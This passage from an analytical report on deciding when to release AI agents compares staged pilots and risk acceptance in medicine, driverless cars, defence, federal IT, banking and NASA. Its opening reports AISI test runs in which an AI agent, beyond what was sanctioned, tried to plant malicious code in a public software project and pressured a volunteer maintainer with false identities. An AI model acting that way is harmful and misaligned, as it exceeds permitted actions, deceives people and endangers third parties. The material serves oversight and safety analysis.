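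In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. However, it acknowledges that several attempts failed only narrowly, and because of people's vigilance rather than technical barriers.

AISI had intended the agents to have internet access, so they had not escaped from a secure environment. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic later replayed the attack on the software project from a particular point in the record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three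 other models. A decision to allow one of those models internet access would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk with Mythos 5.

Giving an agent real access is a release decision, whatever the purpose. The maintainer was exposed to the agent's behaviour just as a customer would have been, without having agreed to take part. AISI deserves some allowance because it was looking for dangerous behaviour and published what it found. It also warns that the conditions were unusual, that some instructions wrongly made the task look impossible by permitted means, and that the agents may at times have believed they were in a simulation. These caveats limit what the runs show about ordinary use, but the maintainer still bore the risk.

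The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. AISI ended every run within an hour of that alert. At full volume, a similar delay at the retailer would affect nearly 2,000 cases before the alert and about 27 in the hour after it, so faster detection would prevent far more harm than a faster shutdown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detection after an incident "will not be enough" and that real-time oversight must be in place from the start.

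AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In August it named three conditions for resuming: tighter internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. Staff could therefore tell when the pause should end. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

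OpenAI has set a less definite condition. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October without live internet access. It will keep that restriction until better safeguards "justify" wider access, but has not explained what would qualify. The restriction looks sensible, and withdrawing access is a step back to an earlier stage. But unless OpenAI says which safeguards would be enough, nobody outside the company can judge whether a later decision to restore access is sound.

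### Medicine asks people before exposing them

New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks mainly at safety and dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 commonly involves 300 to 3,000. Even if none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as about 1 in 1,000, so companies and regulators continue to monitor a drug after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a longer trial showed an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes.

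Limiting a trial or release to a few people doesn't protect them if all of them are exposed before the first result is known. In a London trial in 2006, researchers gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. European regulators later advised researchers to leave time between dosing the first participants. The retailer could likewise let the agent handle its first few live cases one at a time, with somebody checking each payment before the next case starts.

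Participants in clinical trials give informed consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and many large trials have an independent committee that can recommend stopping early. Software pilots rarely have any of these safeguards. The retailer could tell customers that an AI agent will decide their refund and let them choose a clerk instead. The stakes are too low to justify a signed consent form, but customers have a real alternative if they can reach a clerk without a long wait.

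Emergency authorisation of medicines may offer a limited precedent for releasing an agent before the evidence is complete. During a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved medicine if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. Patients must generally be able to learn about these risks and refuse the medicine.

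The evidence can still be extensive. The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020 after a trial with about 44,000 participants, and its main concession was to accept a shorter follow-up than full approval would need. In March 2020 it had authorised hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on much weaker evidence, and it revoked that authorisation eleven weeks later. The refund agent would not qualify on comparable grounds, because slow refunds aren't an emergency and the clerks can process them instead.

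### Driverless cars expose people who never agreed

California lets companies introduce driverless cars in stages, but the people at risk include pedestrians and other drivers who did not choose to take part. In August 2023, the state allowed Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

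On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its response to the collision added to the harm, and observing a system without letting it act can't reveal this kind of failure. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to an earlier stage. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

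The suspension shows that a regulator can reverse a staged release, but that the regulator depends on honest reports from the company. The retailer should therefore collect its own payment records and logs during a live trial.

California tightened its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and a safety case. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather in which it operates, without suspending the company.

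Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that companies must obtain a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, and may then have to meet further mileage and safety-case requirements. The DMV must also find that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before allowing commercial use, but the rules don't define the term.

Mileage alone cannot fill that gap, for the reason Kalra and Paddock gave. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) raises the same doubt about California's rules. Completing the million miles required for heavy trucks without a death would show only that their death rate was less than about 275 times the average for human drivers. The mileage requirement is more useful for finding common failures before the safety driver leaves. FreightWaves' *Autonomous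 truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules, so a company can often gather its early miles elsewhere.

Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but other road users can only rely on public authorities to protect them. California held several rounds of public comment before adopting its rules, which gave people a say but not an individual right to refuse. The dispute has continued in court, where the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers and has jobs at stake as well as safety, sued the state's DMV (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits to test autonomous trucks, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

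### Pilots that never end

A pilot can become a way to avoid the release decision. The agent keeps handling 200 cases a month, nobody reports a serious problem, and after a year the team treats the absence of complaints as approval. Alternatively, managers keep asking for more data without saying how much would be enough, and the retailer pays for both the agent and the clerks indefinitely.

Each stage therefore needs an end date and a number of cases that the team can reach by then. Observation could end after 59,914 cases, or about three months, if the retailer keeps its safety margin of two. The small live trial could end after two months, with 400 cases and a completed practice shutdown, because it could not prove the error rate anyway. When the date arrives, the risk owner has to advance the agent, send it back a stage, abandon it or give a written reason for an extension. If nobody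 decides, the agent's permission to make payments should expire.

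## How defence, information security, banking and spaceflight accept risk in writing

US defence, federal information security, banking and spaceflight all have written procedures for accepting a known risk. A risk owner who wants to proceed before the evidence is complete can learn from them. In each field, someone must assess the risk before anyone may accept it. NASA nevertheless lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after its managers had repeatedly accepted a fault in the booster rockets.

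### Defence: a bigger risk needs a more senior signature

US military programmes manage safety hazards using the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The latest revision, Change 1, is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by the worst accident it could cause. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that costs somebody a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The engineers also rate how likely the accident is. A matrix then combines the two ratings into a level of risk:

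| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who must accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, which make up 11 of the 20 combinations of severity and probability. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. A high risk goes to the head of acquisition for the military service or for the whole department.

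Suppose a faulty valve could kill a crew member. If engineers rate the chance of this as remote, the risk is serious and the executive officer has to sign. If they rate it as improbable, the risk is medium and the programme manager can sign alone, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to argue for the lower rating. The categories are also so broad that two hazards can need the same signature although one is hundreds of times more likely to kill someone. In the standard's sample figures, "remote" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

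For serious and high risks, the users' representative must also formally agree before the official accepts the risk. This representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed and must be at an equivalent level to the accepting official, which makes it harder for that official to pull rank. According to Air Force slides published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, this requirement lets operators and maintainers stop the official from accepting a risk they find unacceptable. They have no such veto over medium risks, including those that could kill them.

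The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further safeguards. The official decides late in the process, after engineers have tried to design the hazard out. If that isn't feasible, the engineers consider design changes that reduce the risk, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally signs, training and protective clothing. They must also check that the chosen safeguards work.

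Officials must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, including during a test. A crew may have to test a prototype long before engineers have applied every safeguard, so somebody has to accept the risk the prototype poses at that time. According to NDIA slides, this rule dates from a policy change in March 2007. The 2012 standard dropped the term "residual mishap risk" as a result.

The standard also grades software by how independently it acts and how much harm it could do, and requires more analysis and testing for the higher grades. If engineers leave out some of this work for software in the top grade, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask the head of acquisition to accept a high risk. This seems a sensible way to treat missing evidence, because a team that skips the work has to persuade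 someone more senior to accept the risk.

An acceptance has no fixed expiry date. But if accident reports or users' experience show that a risk is higher or lower than the engineers thought, an official must accept the revised risk. For the life of the system, the department also keeps a record of the exact configuration that the official accepted.

The rules may change again. Slides from NDIA show that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024 and was considering a new edition. Job titles have already changed in the Air Force, where all program executive officers became portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July, according to a service notice, AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The notice treats the two titles as synonymous until the relevant policies change. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform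 means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes defence secretary Pete Hegseth describing each new executive as the "single accountable official".

### Information security: permission to operate, with conditions

US federal agencies must authorise an information system before using it. ATO Pathways' *CA-6* reproduces the rule, which requires each agency to name a senior official as the system's authorising official. The procedure comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37 and currently in Revision 2.

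The agency first rates the harm a security failure could cause, then chooses protective measures to match and puts them in place. Assessors test whether the measures work. If a failure could cause moderate or high harm, the assessors must be independent of the people who run the system.

Assessors nearly always find weaknesses, and some remain when the official has to decide. The agency lists them in a plan of action and milestones, along with what it will do about each one, who will do it and by when. In Revision 2, NIST moved this plan from the authorisation step to the assessment step. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) follows the same order. Its six assessment tasks end with the plan, before the authorisation step begins. The official therefore sees the unfinished repairs before signing.

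In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the authorisation package contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and the plan of action. The authorising official analyses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it or require more work. Staff can prepare all of this, but the official cannot delegate the signature.

Rise8, a software company, reproduces the four decisions an official can make. The main one is an authorisation to operate. Two others cover security measures that several systems share and systems that another organisation has already authorised. The fourth is a denial, which requires the agency to stop using the system if it is already running.

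Authorisation can come with conditions. For example, the official might allow a new payroll system to run only on the internal network until the agency repairs its login page. The decision also sets an end date, unless the agency monitors the system well enough for ongoing authorisation. Under ongoing authorisation, the official reviews the risk at set intervals and after certain events. NIST expects the agency to plan this monitoring while it is still designing or buying the system.

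People whose records are in the system have no say in authorising it. A senior privacy official must approve the privacy plan before it reaches the authorising official, but the privacy official also works for the agency.

An end date helps only if somebody enforces it. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, reported that 11 of its major systems were running without valid authorisation. He recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down, but it kept them running. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. The lapsed authorisations may not have caused the theft, but they show that an agency can ignore an expiry date when shutting down the system is inconvenient.

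### Banking: using a model before validation is complete

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In 2011, two US regulators issued guidance on the risk of relying on a wrong or misused model. It became known as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number.

SR 11-7 called for validation by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Validators were to examine the model's design, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and monitor it in use. The guidance asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge to find the model's faults and enough influence to get them corrected. If validators found significant faults, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly limit its use until the faults were fixed.

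The guidance allowed banks to use models they couldn't fully validate in advance, for instance because a new product had no price history. The bank then had to record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and compensate with other controls. Staff who oversaw models could also grant a temporary exception to the usual validation, with a deadline for finishing it and limits on the model's use, such as a cap on the value of trades that relied on it.

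In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model of the trading risk in the bank's chief investment office, although some required improvements were unfinished. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own investigation found in 2013 that staff had run the model through spreadsheets they updated by hand, and that an error in one formula had made the risk look smaller. The office's trades lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The model was only one of several causes, but the approval had given managers a reassuring number before the bank had met all the conditions of that approval.

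Three regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and withdrew several related documents, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) says that banks should tailor their approach to their size, complexity and use of models. It also quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

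The current guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because, according to the OCC, which regulates national banks, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a bank using an agent is still subject to regulators' general expectations about managing risk. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they issue something more specific, banks have to work out the details themselves, a complaint made in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A bank could choose to apply the 2011 rules on independence and temporary exceptions to an agent, but no regulator requires it to.

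### NASA's waivers before the Challenger disaster

A NASA waiver releases a programme from a requirement that it doesn't meet. Before each shuttle flight, NASA also held a flight readiness review, in which contractors and project managers certified their parts of the shuttle to successively higher levels of management, up to headquarters. An unresolved problem with a critical part counted as a launch constraint, which blocked the flight until engineers fixed the problem or managers recorded a good reason to fly anyway.

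The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, with the second as a backup to the first. Tests showed that the joint could open slightly when the booster ignited, so the backup might not seal. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a working backup for such a part, but in March 1983 managers approved a waiver of that requirement.

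Hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Erosion appeared again in early 1984 and became common. Engineers calculated that a ring could still seal after losing more rubber than they had seen any ring lose, and managers treated the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its joints at about 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas blew past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told the next readiness review that this was undesirable but acceptable.

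On a flight that April, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights. In August, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the history of the damage and recommended fixing the joint, but concluded that the shuttle could keep flying in the meantime. Five days before Challenger's last launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the erosion problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint.

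On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, during which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They came back with a signed recommendation to launch.

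The air temperature at launch the next morning was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven crew members died.

### How a known fault came to seem normal

President Reagan appointed a commission chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers to investigate. In its June 1986 report, the commission blamed the failed joint and a flawed decision to launch. Jesse Moore, who gave the final approval at headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, had not known about the launch constraint or its six waivers when they reviewed the flight. They also did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The commission found that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider a constraint or a waiver.

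The commission also found that managers saw each safe landing as a reason to think the next flight was less risky. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette". A ring that burns partway through shows that the design isn't working as intended, even if the ring holds and the crew returns safely.

Managers had also made the mistake of looking only at flights with damaged rings. Among those flights, temperature seemed to make little difference, because damage had occurred in warm weather too. The commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

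In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the "normalisation of deviance". A group gradually comes to regard as normal what it would once have rejected. According to Vaughan, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it and classified it as acceptable, and the shuttle then flew safely. Each decision became the starting point for the next. The original design allowed no O-ring erosion, but by 1985 the engineers were asking how much was safe. Vaughan rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

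Vaughan argued that this was made easier because tight budgets and schedules had made it routine at NASA to fly with known problems, and because reports lost details and expressions of doubt as they moved up the hierarchy. The second point agrees with the commission's finding about what Moore and Aldrich didn't know.

The two accounts point to different remedies. If the main problem was poor communication, NASA needed to tell more senior people about the waivers. But headquarters heard about the damaged rings in August 1985 and let the flights continue, even though the commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require repairs first. This supports Vaughan's account, because telling more people doesn't help if they all compare the latest damage with the last damage somebody accepted. Restating the original requirement in each waiver would have made the drift easier to see. Her theory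 explains less about the final evening, when the engineers closest to the problem said the launch was not acceptable and their own managers overruled them.

### Independent technical authority at NASA

NASA redesigned the joint, set up a new safety office at headquarters and resumed flights in 1988. The commission had also recommended that NASA adopt a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints, and that the flight commander or a representative attend the readiness review.

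In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which investigators had usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw close parallels with Challenger. It also found that NASA's safety staff weren't truly independent, because much of their funding came from the programmes they checked.

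The board recommended a separate technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA introduced one under its chief engineer in 2005 and later divided it into three branches, for engineering, safety and health.

NASA's 2021 rules for spaceflight programmes, NPR 7120.5F, separate three roles in accepting a risk to human safety. The technical authority must agree that the case is technically sound and the risk acceptable. The people who will take the risk, or their official representative, must consent to it. The manager in charge then formally accepts it. A technical authority who disagrees can take the dispute to higher management.

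The new arrangement still lets the head of NASA overrule the experts. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the launch of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove he was right. But he knew about the objections and took public responsibility for the decision, whereas in 1986 nobody told the senior managers that anyone had objected.

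### Comparing the four schemes

| | Defence | Information security | Banking, under the 2011 guidance | NASA, under the 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | An official whose rank depends on the risk | One senior authorising official | Staff who oversee models, for temporary exceptions | The manager in charge |
| What must be known first? | Severity and probability of each known hazard | Assessment results and unresolved weaknesses | Validation results, or what is missing and why | The technical case for accepting the risk |
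| Do those exposed have a voice? | Yes, for serious and high risks, through a representative | No direct voice | No | Yes, the crew must consent |
| Does the acceptance expire? | No fixed date, but a changed risk needs a new signature | Yes, unless regular reviews replace the end date | Exceptions have deadlines | Only if the waiver sets a limit |
| Who can refuse? | The signing official and, for serious and high risks, the users' representative | The authorising official | Validators and oversight staff can restrict or reject a model | The manager, the technical authority and the crew |

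All of these schemes require an assessment as well as a signature, but the assessment can be incomplete. Defence engineers can describe a probability in words if they have no figures, and a bank could use a model that it hadn't fully validated. Somebody still has to investigate and write down what is missing, so that the person who signs knows which gaps they are accepting. The defence rule applies only to "known" hazards, so nobody signs for any that the engineers missed.

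It is easiest to give people a direct say in a risk when there are few of them and they work for the organisation. Seven astronauts can each consent to a flight, and a command can speak for its soldiers. The millions of people in a government database or a bank's lending model can't take part in the same way, and neither the information security scheme nor the banking scheme gives them a representative with a veto. Members of the public therefore have less say than astronauts and soldiers, who usually know far more about the risks they face.

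Old acceptances can also accumulate. The Columbia board found that the shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy it, and that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. End dates like those federal agencies use would at least have forced somebody to review them again, if the shuttle could not fly on an expired waiver.

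The right to refuse offers little protection when its holder depends on the people who want to proceed. Thiokol could have kept to its recommendation not to launch Challenger, but the Rogers Commission concluded that its managers reversed it, against their engineers' advice, to accommodate a major customer. Under the defence standard, the users' representative comes from outside the programme and is at the same level as the accepting official, which partly addresses this problem. NASA's technical authorities likewise don't depend on the programme's managers for their budget.

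## When a signed risk acceptance is enough to release an agent

Suppose the retailer doesn't want to spend months observing the refund agent before letting it pay customers. The agent has passed all 300 test cases, and the project team asks the head of customer refunds to sign a risk acceptance. Officials in defence, information security and spaceflight receive an assessment of the risk before they sign. The head of refunds would have only the 300 test results, which are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, but the retailer requires fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 cases.

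### The argument against accepting an unknown risk

The argument against letting her sign has two premises:

1. A person can accept a risk only if somebody can state it, which means giving at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it could be.
2. If nobody has validated an agent's behaviour, nobody can state how likely it is to cause harm.

If both are true, a manager who signs for an unvalidated agent has agreed to go ahead without knowing what she is accepting.

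The first premise follows from ISO's definition of risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. One objection is that people often accept unknown risks. A patient who has run out of treatments may take an experimental drug although nobody knows what it will do to her, and few people would call her consent invalid. But she would bear the harm herself and her alternative is worse, whereas the head of refunds has clerks who can do the work, and some of the harm would fall on customers.

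She could also guess the error rate. An estimate can be useful without being precise, but with no evidence behind it, the number in the record would mostly reflect how optimistic she was. One manager might guess that the agent will get 1 case in 10,000 wrong, and another might guess 1 in 100. At 20,000 cases a month, the first guess means 2 wrong refunds and the second means 200.

The second premise is too strong, because validation is a matter of degree. The 300 tests allow the head of refunds to state an upper limit, provided the test cases resemble real ones and the graders caught every mistake. These conditions are hard to check for an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, warns that small wording changes can alter the results of security evaluations, which only partly reproduce real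 conditions. The agencies conclude that reliable validation of an agent's security is currently "nearly impossible".

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This suggests that an organisation can also make a risk clear enough to state by limiting the harm instead of measuring how often it happens.

### Limiting the loss instead of measuring the error rate

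The head of refunds doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate if something outside the agent limits the damage. Suppose the agent handles n cases, the payment system rejects any refund above c, and the agent pays wrongly in a share p of the cases. Then:

loss ≤ p × n × c ≤ n × c

The second step holds because p can't be more than 1, so she can work out the largest possible loss, n × c, without knowing p.

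| Release | Monthly loss she can state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 cases, $500 cap, no evidence about behaviour | At most $10 million | The payment system enforces the cap and allows one refund per case |
| 20,000 cases, $500 cap, 300 clean tests | About $99,400 at the 95% upper limit | The same controls, and tests that represent live use |
| 200 cases, $50 cap | At most $10,000 | The payment system enforces the cap and the number of payments |

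The $10,000 limit is the lowest figure and the easiest to defend, because it would hold even if the agent paid every customer wrongly. The $99,400 figure would be too low if the tests had missed a common kind of failure. If the head of refunds has authority to write off $25,000 a month, she could sign for the small release, but not for either version of the full one.

This approach still requires evidence about the payment system. Testers should try to make a payment of $51, a 201st payment in the same month, and two payments at the same instant, in case the system counts them as one. They should also look for other ways the agent could give away money, such as store credit or a free replacement. These checks are much easier than predicting how an agent will respond to thousands of customers.

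Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends the same kind of control in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as access controls that stop an agent from using a tool, over written instructions not to use it. Where an organisation can't set such a limit, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

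IMDA also describes how the drug company MSD handles agents built into its suppliers' software. The suppliers test their agents within their own products, but may not have thoroughly tested what the agents do across several companies' systems. By default, MSD confines each agent to the supplier's product to contain the remaining risk, rather than running its own tests. This is MSD's own account and includes no figures on incidents, but it shows a large company using limits in place of evidence about behaviour.

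The method works only on a small scale. To keep the possible loss on all 20,000 cases within $25,000, the retailer would have to cap each refund at $1.25. A monthly cap on total payments wouldn't solve this either, because it can't be lower than the total that customers are owed. The retailer needs evidence about how the agent behaves to move from 200 cases to the full workload.

When each agent has its own loss limit, it can also be easy to overlook the organisation's total possible loss. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many of a company's agents may use the same model, so that one weakness affects them all at once. If the retailer had 30 agents with a $10,000 limit each, it could lose $300,000 in a bad month. Each owner might have signed within her authority while nobody had approved the total, so someone more senior needs to keep a list of acceptances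 and limit the total.

The $10,000 limit doesn't cover valid refunds that the agent refuses. To deal with these, the retailer can let the agent pay refunds but not refuse them, and have a clerk decide every request the agent would have refused. At 200 cases a month, this is little extra work.

The 300 tests are worth running even if the limit holds whatever the agent does. An agent that gets half its cases wrong would annoy customers and waste the trial, and the retailer can discover that error rate more cheaply in testing.

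### Why the limit doesn't work for customer data

In the small release, a wrong refund costs at most $50. Nobody can set a similar limit on the harm from showing one customer's data to another, because the harm depends on who sees it. A stranger might ignore a customer's address, but a violent former partner might use it to find them. The retailer could restrict the agent to revealing one record a month, but a single record could be enough to cause serious harm. That harm would also fall on the customer, who didn't sign the risk acceptance.

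The head of refunds should therefore remove the permission that creates this risk rather than accept it. The planned database barrier does this by limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's records. The agent should also keep no memory between conversations, since IMDA considers the risk higher when an agent can store sensitive data between sessions. If the retailer wants to check for accounts that share an address, which can be a sign of fraud, a conventional program can search the database and alert a clerk.

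The database has to check permission at each request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component supplied by another company. The agent keeps relying on the earlier permission, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer that tested its database barrier only once, at launch, could be open to the same attack.

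The retailer already accepts this risk with its clerks, who can look up any customer, but that doesn't justify accepting it with the agent. Clerks need the access to do their jobs, and the retailer has years of experience with them and can find out how often they misuse it. The agent has no such record and can do its job without the access. If a task did require an agent to read many people's records, the retailer would need more than a signature: it would need strong evidence about how the agent behaves.

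### Conditions for a valid acceptance

The harm an owner accepts should be bounded and reversible, although refunds don't fully meet this condition. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, along with sending messages and permanently deleting data. The retailer can ask a customer to return $50 but may never get it back. When the money at risk is the organisation's own, it is reasonable to require only that the owner can absorb the whole loss. IMDA also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which would let the agent make small refunds without a clerk's approval.

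Reversing an action may not reverse its effects. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, told IMDA that it scores each kind of internal IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. But if an intruder tricked the agent into resetting an employee's password, changing it again would not undo what the intruder had already read.

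The person who signs must understand what she is accepting and be able to refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using only components whose owner "fully understands and accepts the risks". Taken literally, this would rule out every large language model, since nobody fully understands how one reaches its answers. With a bounded acceptance, the signatory only has to understand what the agent can access, how much it could cost and how to stop it.

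Kovrr's *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026) lists five facts that somebody without technical training can check before release:

- every system and data store the agent can reach;
- which of its actions staff can undo;
- whose identity it uses, and whether logs show its actions as its own;
- how long a practice shutdown took;
- who sponsors it, and what event will end its use.

Kovrr sells software for recording such facts, so it has an interest in this approach. It argues that a release gate should require facts rather than assessments such as benchmark results, because people negotiate over assessments and the side with more time wins. That sounds plausible, but none of the five facts shows how often the agent will be wrong. They could be enough for a release with a $10,000 limit, but not for one in which the retailer could lose $10 million.

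Kovrr also distinguishes a reviewer who can block a release from one who can only record a concern. It advises security staff to assess the agent and leave the decision to the manager who will answer for the consequences. But this manager usually wants the savings and is unlikely to refuse. The World Economic Forum requires two approvals, one from the person who runs the deployment and one from the person accountable for its risk. The retailer could also charge wrong refunds to the head of refunds' budget, which would give her a reason not to sign too easily.

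She should not accept serious harm on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. Because this condition covers only serious harm, it mostly avoids the objection that every business exposes strangers to some risk and that a shop could never open if it needed everybody's consent. A retailer can make up for a small harm, such as a customer waiting an extra day for $30, with an apology and perhaps a voucher, but it can't put right the harm to someone whose address has reached a stalker.

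Agreeing to the retailer's terms when placing an order does little to show that customers accept the risk, because few people read such terms and a customer who needs her money back has little choice. A notice offering a clerk instead of the agent would be better, but it would not reach everyone. If the order is a gift, the record includes the address of the recipient, who will never see the notice. A customer's right to accept a chance of slower or clumsier service for herself doesn't let her agree to a disclosure that would harm somebody else.

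The law must also allow the release, because a manager can't waive a customer's legal rights by signing a form. Following guidance doesn't remove those rights either. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Lawyers may disagree about how an old law applies to an agent, and a company that waited for certainty might wait for years. The owner can reasonably go ahead on written legal advice that the release is probably lawful. If the advice is that the release would break the law, her signature isn't enough to release the agent.

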